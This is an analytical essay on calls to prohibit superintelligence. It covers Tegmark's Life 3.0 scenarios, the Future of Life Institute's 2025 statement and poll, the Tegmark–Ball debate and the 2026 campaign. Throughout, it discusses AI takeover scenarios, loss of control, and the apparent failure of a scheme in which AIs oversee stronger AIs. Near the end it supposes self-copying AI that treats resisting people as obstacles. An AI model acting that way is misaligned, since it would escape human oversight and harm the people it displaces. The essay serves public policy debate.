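| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to a rival 93 days behind |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 4.5 months | 1.6 times |
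| 1 month | 8 times |
| 2 weeks | 100 times |
| 1 week | 10,000 times |

A lead that means little today could therefore become very large even if it stays the same length in time. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, a 93-day lead would make the leader's software quality about 1.6 times that of its rival near the start, and about 12 times once the doubling time has fallen to two weeks. The second figure is below the 100 in the table because doublings were slower earlier in those 93 days. These ratios of software quality may not translate directly into intelligence or power.

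Some of this effect may already be visible. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a three-month lead now amounts to nearly twice as many points as in 2023.

The calculation assumes that the lead stays the same length. Rivals could shorten it by hiring the leader's staff or by training their own models on the outputs of the leader's model. A company that kept its best model private would prevent such training, and could use the model to speed up its own research. But if software then approached a limit, the leader would slow down and a rival three months behind would soon reach the same level.

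The leader would therefore have about three months to turn its temporary advantage into something rivals could not undo. The Omegas' method would be too slow, since they needed years to build trusted news channels and win elections. The chief executive in Tegmark's totalitarian version, who takes power with new weapons, could succeed only if he could build and deploy them in that time.

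## The call to prohibit superintelligence

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark did not ask anyone to stop this race. At the end of chapter 4 he calls "what will happen" a trick question, because the people who build a technology strongly influence the result. He asks readers which future they want, and in chapter 5 he describes twelve. In four of these, something prevents anyone from creating a superintelligence, or at least a second one.

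A gatekeeper AI would be a superintelligence built to stop anyone making another and otherwise to interfere as little as possible. People would keep control of their own affairs, but technology might stagnate for ever. The gatekeeper's developers would first have to ensure that its goal survived recursive self-improvement. In "reversion", the Omegas kill most of humanity with an engineered pandemic and leave about 100 million people farming with early medieval tools. That delays superintelligence by about a thousand years, but leaves everyone defenceless against the next large asteroid. A society without property might have no incentive to build superintelligence, though Tegmark doubts that this would last.

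Tegmark's scenario closest to a legal ban is "1984", in which a global surveillance state forbids advanced AI research for thousands of years. He calls a global totalitarian state the "only viable path to broad relinquishment of technology". He argues that if some countries give up a transformative technology and others keep it, those that keep it gradually gain enough wealth and power to take over. His example is the First Opium War, which China lost to Britain. The Chinese had invented gunpowder but had developed firearms less aggressively than the Europeans.

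A ban on superintelligence alone would be much narrower than the relinquishment Tegmark had in mind. He comes closer to his later position elsewhere in the book, in a passage Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias. He says there that two problems need solving before anyone develops superintelligence: how to make an AI keep the goals people give it, and who should choose those goals. The conditions his institute set in 2025, on safety and public consent, correspond fairly closely to these problems.

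### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training more powerful systems for six months. More than 33,700 people signed it, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

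On 22 October 2025 the institute published the Superintelligence Statement, which sets two conditions instead of a time limit. Tegmark gave his reasons the following month in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He said that as recently as about 2019 most professors he knew thought AI with a human-level command of language was decades away, and that they were all wrong. Research on control had not kept up, he said, and he thought people were closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it.

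Tegmark and three MIT students had studied what he called the most popular approach to control, in which people would use AIs to supervise stronger AIs in a series of steps. The approach failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. This figure is the failure rate of one approach in a model, not an estimate of the odds of losing control in practice. Tegmark invited anyone with a better idea to publish it.

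He also thinks delaying superintelligence would sacrifice little, because controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, already offer large benefits. He would rather have superintelligence safely in 20 years than rush to build it in three.

### The wording of the statement

The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't define superintelligence, but a note above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers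 and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, requires the AI to outperform all humans only at "most" cognitive tasks. An AI that beat everyone at 60% of tasks and failed at the rest would be superintelligence by the press release's definition but not by the note's. Current AI is very good at some kinds of work and poor at others, so a law would have to specify which definition applied.

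The statement also doesn't say who would decide that its conditions had been met. Scientists rarely vote on whether they have reached a consensus, so a government would need a body to declare one and would have to choose whose opinions counted. People at AI companies know the systems best but have money at stake. In the debate, Tegmark said that independent experts without such conflicts should judge. The statement doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk either. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a supporter's commentary, takes the safety condition to mean that the risk of everyone dying, or of people losing control over the future, must be very low but not zero.

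Even the word "prohibition" is open to interpretation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the statement, says in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and he sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same press release, Tegmark says experts want to ban superintelligence, and the institute's newsletter for that month is titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

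Russell's reading resembles drug regulation, under which a company may develop a drug and test it on volunteers but may not sell it until the regulator approves it. But the statement's prohibition covers development too, so on a literal reading researchers could not build a superintelligence even in a sealed laboratory to test whether it was safe.

The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry. They signed for different reasons. Tegmark said that Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, while others feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity.

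AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on launch day. The institute reported over 15,000 by that evening and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. In June 2026 its list of open letters showed 134,015, about four times as many as had signed the 2023 letter. People choose whether to sign, so these numbers can't measure how close scientists or the public are to a consensus.

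### What the poll asked

The institute released a US poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the firm surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The firm described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks.

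They then gave their opinion on how superhuman AI should be developed:

| Position on superhuman AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The 34% and 11% come from subtracting published figures, so rounding may affect them slightly. The first two rows add up to the 64% that the institute quotes for waiting until superintelligence is shown to be safe. That 64% includes people who never want it.

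In the press release, and again in the debate, Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figure appears to cover everyone except the 5% in the last row, including the 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI as normal business and people with ambiguous views or none. It would be accurate to say that 95% did not choose the fastest option and that 64% objected to development under current conditions. The institute also describes the 5% as the only supporters of the unregulated status quo, but people who favour normal business processes arguably support it too, which would bring the total to 16%.

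Other questions covered one approach at a time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. On a separate question, 64% favoured an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. But respondents could support several approaches, and the three most popular included regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, which are very different in practice. Of the respondents who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development. Most Americans in the poll wanted caution, but their views on particular policies were less settled.

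If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% in the poll might accept it, but the 30% who never want it would presumably still object. The statement doesn't specify how much support would count as public buy-in, or whether people outside the United States would have a say.

### When one accident is too many

The statement makes no claim about takeoff speed. Poll respondents read a description saying that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, yet Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected the step to be quick. Tegmark said in the debate that superintelligence would concern him whether it was three or ten years away, because the important question was whether anyone could control it.

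Tegmark had already argued for acting in advance in Life 3.0. People learned to use fire, made repeated mistakes with it, and then invented fire extinguishers, alarms and fire brigades. Tegmark thinks learning from mistakes works as long as accidents do less harm than the technology does good. As technology becomes more powerful, a single accident could eventually outweigh all the benefits, and safety work then has to come first. In the debate, he said hydrogen bombs are already past that point and superintelligence is even further past it. He said a nuclear war might leave 1% of Americans alive, while losing control of a superintelligence could leave nobody alive.

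A fast takeoff would make this problem worse. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems would probably cause smaller accidents first, and legislators could respond. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in days, legislators might get no such warnings, or have no time to act on them.

Takeoff speed would also affect which systems a prohibition had to cover. If a human-level AI could make itself superintelligent over a weekend, inspectors might find out too late, so the law would have to restrict systems well short of superintelligence. Some of those would be the useful tools that Tegmark wants to keep. A fast takeoff therefore strengthens the case for a prohibition but also means that it would restrict more of these tools.

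Hanson doubts that technology in general needs more precaution as it becomes more powerful. Tegmark's book gives nuclear reactors as an example of sensible precaution, but Hanson writes of nuclear power in Overcoming Bias that "we have arguably killed it due to excessive proactive regulation". Tegmark still used reactors as a model in the debate. He said that a company had to calculate that the risk of a meltdown was below one in 10,000 years before building a reactor, but could choose its own design.

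Hanson's example shows that precaution can be expensive, but reactor accidents have not threatened everyone's survival. He recognises that Tegmark regards future AI as a huge outlier in this respect, but objects that the book doesn't show this. He also criticises Tegmark's earlier campaign against autonomous weapons. He argues that few military technologies ever get banned, so a good candidate has to be both unusually harmful and unusually easy to police. Superintelligence might be harmful enough. The very large computing clusters that leading developers now use are hard to hide, which would help in policing a ban, but enforcement would become harder if better software reduced the need for them.

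### The debate with Dean Ball

Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. His main objection was that a law would have to define superintelligence and would end up banning systems people want. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, greatly accelerated science and become a better programmer and legal reasoner than anyone alive. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the risks that worried Tegmark. He feared that in practice governments would draw the line at a particular model, for example by allowing GPT-6 and banning GPT-7.

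Tegmark replied that a law need not mention superintelligence. He proposed an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Developers would have to show the agency that a system would not cause certain harms, such as overthrowing the government or teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and independent experts would assess the evidence. He said the statement was deliberately vague, because public agreement on the need for a ban would give experts a reason to work out the details, as had happened with child pornography.

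His main example was thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. It actually injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were in the United States, where an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug, so the real history supports his argument better than his version does.

Ball doubted that the comparison with other industries would work. Aviation regulators set standards for a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbines, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Ball couldn't see what the equivalent would be for a system as general as an AI model. He also expected the agency's responsibilities to grow. It might begin by asking whether a model could take over the world and end up blocking useful models because they threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that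 this was a real danger and said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government.

Ball preferred to regulate physical bottlenecks, such as companies that make DNA to order, and to let courts award damages for other harms. He conceded that lawsuits would not cover the worst disasters, because the damages could exceed everything a company owned. Tegmark objected that if everyone was extinct, there would be no one for the company to pay.

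Ball then argued that any ban on development would have to exempt some approved group, because researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. That group would have a monopoly on a very powerful technology. Ball feared tyranny more than any other outcome, and he thought licensing would make it more likely. Tegmark's own book had linked prohibition with tyranny in the "1984" scenario.

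Tegmark's position on China has changed a lot since Life 3.0, in which a country that gives up a powerful technology loses to one that keeps it. In the debate he distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which a country could win with AI tools it controlled, from a race to release superintelligence that nobody could control. He called the second a "suicide race" because even the winner would lose power, and he expected the Chinese Communist Party to stop its own companies from joining it. As evidence, he repeated Elon Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China instead of the party. Tegmark said China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The story is second-hand, and China had already regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022.

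Ball thought the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down while others did not. Tegmark's argument works only if governments believe that nobody can control superintelligence. A government that trusted its own scientists to control it would still have a reason to race, especially if a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

Ball also worried that regulation would lock in mistaken assumptions. FDA trials test drugs in large groups, on the assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone, and he said this was a poor fit for personalised cancer treatments. He thought rules written now for future AI would have similar faults and would prevent "a lot of wonderful possibilities". Tegmark pointed out that Ball wanted to reform the FDA, not abolish it, and asked why AI should have no equivalent.

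They also disagreed about the danger. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI remained unregulated. The estimates are for different outcomes, but Shapira, who moderated, thought the gap between them explained most of the disagreement over policy.

Part of that gap concerns recursive self-improvement. Ball said that people had used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and neither had led to a runaway process. Tegmark replied that humans had always been part of those loops and had kept them slow. Without people, he thought, growth could resemble a nuclear chain reaction, with more progress in a month than in a thousand years. The value of a prohibition therefore depends partly on how soon AI could do all AI research.

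### The campaign in 2026

On 9 February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules. Later that month, commenting on an ultimatum from the US Department of War, Tegmark said that people's safety and basic rights should not depend on "a company's internal policy" and that legislators should write red lines into law, according to the institute. In March a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced "pro-human" principles. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, dated 24 March in the institute's list of open letters, warns against replacing people in more and more roles and calls for trustworthy AI that strengthens communities. By November the institute listed a Pro-Human Assembly among its recent projects.

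During the campaign, governments have adopted policies far narrower than a prohibition. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies in March to work with the Future of Life Institute on a form for reporting harm from AI and on training for crisis counsellors. In autumn 2025 California's governor had signed SB 53, a law that requires AI companies to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and creates a way to report serious incidents. The institute called the law's transparency requirements a landmark, but the law doesn't stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

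Tegmark now talks about superintelligence as a new species. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026) summarises his reasoning in Ukrainian, from an interview with the physicist Brian Keating. A species maintains its own complexity and copies itself. AI can already copy itself, and intelligent robots could build factories to make more robots. Such machines could harm people without hating them. If they wanted to cover California with data centres and residents resisted, they might treat the residents as an obstacle. Tegmark asked Keating why humans should agree to give up control. In *Life 3.0*, he had asked readers whether they wanted humans or machines in control and left the answer to them.
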